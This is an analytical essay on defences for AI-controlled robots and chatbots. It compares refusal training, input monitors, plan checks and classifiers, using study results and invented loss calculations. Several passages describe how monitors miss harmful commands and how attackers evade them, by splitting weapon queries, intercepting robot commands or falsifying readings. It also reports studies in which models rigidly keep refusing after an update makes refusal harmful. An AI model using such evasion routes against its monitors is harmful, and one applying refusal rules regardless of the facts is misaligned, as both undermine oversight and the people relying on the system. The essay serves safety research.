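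In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested whether models change their decisions when the situation changes. They gave 12 models 351 written safety dilemmas, each with four possible actions, then added an update that made the previously correct action harmful. When a model had chosen correctly before the update, it kept the same action afterwards 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions altered in the same way.

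The models had usually understood the update. Choi and Kwon examined 121 written failures from 11 models, and 10 of the models acknowledged the new facts every time. In 76% of the failures, the model said it would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation. More of the usual refusal training could make this worse, because the model has already learned the rule and applies it where it does harm.

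Some of this resistance to updates may be reasonable, because a real attacker could lie about the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as possible manipulation in 67% of its failures. The dilemmas were also text, so they show only that a model can have the relevant facts and still fail to act on them. They don't measure how often this would happen in a robot.

Vision-language-action models are an even clearer exception. The π0.5 model that Karne and Balaji tested carried out nearly every harmful task, so any monitor that catches a reasonable share of harmful commands would do better than the model's own refusals. But training can teach these models to refuse, as it did for Chen and colleagues' model. The case for a changed ranking is strongest when a developer has trained the machine itself to refuse and the monitor reads only text.

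The ranking may also depend on who controls the hardware. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects developers to run models on the robot itself, as self-driving cars do, to avoid delays and dropped connections. A chatbot's monitor usually runs on the developer's servers, where the user can't reach it. Someone who has the robot might be able to switch off a separate monitor, but removing trained refusals takes more work. Refusal training therefore has some advantage against a robot's owner, but none against a visitor who can only speak to the robot.

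### The case that only the monitor's view matters

In the invented example, the ranking reversed because the model had camera images and the monitor did not. A developer could remove that difference by giving the monitor the same images and conversation. The monitor can be any model, even a copy of the one it protects. It also has only one task, so it does not have to weigh the danger against an instruction to help.

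Choi and Kwon's second test supports this. They wrote 24 scenarios in which an AI agent has to choose an action and new readings make the cautious choice harmful. In one, a process on a file server looks like a routine backup until a monitor shows that it is encrypting the files. Waiting for a person to review the process was reasonable before that reading, but now lets the attack finish. In another, a robot arm is swinging towards a worker. They then used four kinds of check to assess the harmful choices and the correct ones.

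| Check | Information about the situation | Harmful choices caught | Correct choices wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | No | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Language model with a fixed policy | No | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| The same language model | Yes | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, went from catching nothing to catching everything once it had the facts. It had stuck to the outdated action in 38% of the earlier dilemmas, where it had to choose for itself. Those scenarios were different, so this is only weak evidence that models judge better than they act.

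Choi and Kwon treat the perfect score as an upper bound. The judge received the decisive facts in writing, whereas a robot's monitor would have to extract them from images and might miss the hand or the cliff. Even with 24 out of 24 caught, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. Nobody tried to deceive the judge with false readings, but a monitor that relies on scene information gives an attacker something else to falsify.

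The information available to the monitor is probably not all that matters. In Karne and Balaji's test, people recognised most of the implied harmful purposes from the text alone, while monitors given the same text missed nearly all of them. Camera images might not have helped, because the kitchen looks the same whatever the reason for the task. The researchers conclude that a robot's monitor may need to reason about the consequences of an action, such as who will touch a hot stove.

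The threshold mattered too. Karne and Balaji set several thresholds using harmless robot instructions. For each threshold, they measured how often a task with an implied harmful purpose went unflagged and π0.5 completed it. Because π0.5 can't refuse, this share can serve as q. The table shows their results for WildGuard. The losses again use the invented values h = 0.001 and S = 1,000, and assume the harm is implied in every harmful command.

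| Harmless instructions flagged | Harmful tasks completed without a flag | Loss if C = 1 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.4% | 58% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 2.8% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 5.6% | 33% | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9.9% | 13% | 0.23 | 1.11 |

The strictest setting is best if a wrongful block has a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 the most permissive of the four settings is best and the strictest is worse than having no monitor. The monitor receives the same text in every row. The percentages are very uncertain because the thresholds were set with only 71 harmless instructions, and the 58% could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At the strictest setting, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the harmful tasks, much worse than WildGuard.

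A monitor can catch only the harmful requests that are detectable from its inputs, and its training and threshold determine how many of those it catches. Giving it camera images would remove refusal training's main advantage on robots, but the monitor might still not outperform refusal training as it did in the text example.

### The case for putting a plan check first

Some researchers would prioritise a defence that acts later than refusal training or input monitoring. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* accepts that safety training improves a model's usual behaviour. But when a trained model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing in the model stops the unsafe command from reaching the robot's motors. The paper therefore calls for two external gates that the model cannot bypass, one to reject inappropriate plans and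 another to keep each movement within physical limits.

A check on the robot can also catch attacks that refusal training and input monitors cannot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes an attacker who intercepts the messages between a robot and a model in the cloud, and replaces a command to stop with a command to continue. The user's request is harmless and the model's output is correct, so only a check on the command the robot receives can help.

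Late checks can also make false alarms less harmful by changing an action instead of stopping it. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a filter for navigation robots that translates written safety instructions into limits on where and how the robot may move, then keeps it as close as possible to its planned path within those limits. *Modular Safety Guardrails* gives the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards it. A fixed rule might make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. A better system would slow it down, keep it a metre from the child instead of the 30 centimetres needed to avoid a collision, and have it put the pan down further away. If C is low enough, a check can intervene more often.

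These are good reasons to have a plan check, but they don't show that it catches more harmful commands than the other defences. Even a check that the model can't bypass can approve a dangerous plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails* is a position paper and illustrates its design with hypothetical cases.

Experimental results for plan checks vary widely. RoboGuard cut successful attacks by about 97% in simulations by Ravichandran and colleagues, but stopped only 14% of the harmful instructions that had got past the model in Yeke and colleagues' broader test. If the robot in the invented example had both refusal training and a plan check, a 97% cut would lower the share of harmful commands carried out from 34% to about 1%, while a 14% cut would lower it to about 29%. A plan check could therefore be by far the best defence or a minor addition, depending on how well its plans and maps represent the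 danger. On a VLA, which does not write a plan, the check has even less information to examine.

Extra checks can also cause problems. *Modular Safety Guardrails* warns that if every gate applies its strictest standard, the robot will reject good plans and stop unnecessarily. A gate built from a language model may also share training data with the model it checks, and so make the same mistakes.

Robey and colleagues don't rank the defences they propose for robots. Hamed Hassani, who worked on the paper, told GRASP Lab that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." Karne and Balaji also want both monitors that reason about consequences and robot training that preserves the model's ability to recognise harm. For planners, the evidence supports adding a plan check, but not ranking it above both refusal training and a monitor that receives the scene.

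### Text that would help a person do physical harm

A request for weapon-making instructions could lead to far more deaths than a robot accident, but the ranking for text misuse should still apply, because the system produces text whose danger depends very little on the user's surroundings. Oxford Martin School makes the same distinction between chatbots and robots. A camera image of the room would add almost nothing to the information a monitor gets from the words.

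The subject is also narrow enough for a developer to write detailed rules and train a monitor on them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained this way, stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that had got past Claude's refusal training. There is no similar result for a monitor on a robot.

Physical threats differ from ordinary text misuse mainly in the size of S. Suppose only one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, but each harmful answer does 1,000,000 units of harm (these numbers are also invented). With the chatbot's original rates, the loss is 1.005 for refusal training and 0.502 for the monitor, so the ranking stays the same. But false alarms now matter much less. Cutting the share of harmful requests that get through from 5% to 4% would save 0.1 units per request, enough to justify blocking another 10% of harmless requests if each block does 1 unit of harm.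 Blocking a vaccine researcher may do much more harm than that.

A single message does not always show whether a request is harmful. Attackers can split a weapons question into harmless-looking parts, and the same biology question may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack. But a developer can give a monitor the missing information from the rest of the conversation, the answer or the user's identity, as Anthropic did with the answer in its exchange classifier.

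The distinction could become less clear as robots improve. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that a capable robot could gather a weapon's components, assemble them and put the weapon in a crowded place without human help. An attacker could then ask for a series of ordinary errands instead of instructions. Each errand might look harmless as text, so a text-only monitor would have the same weakness as in the hot water example.
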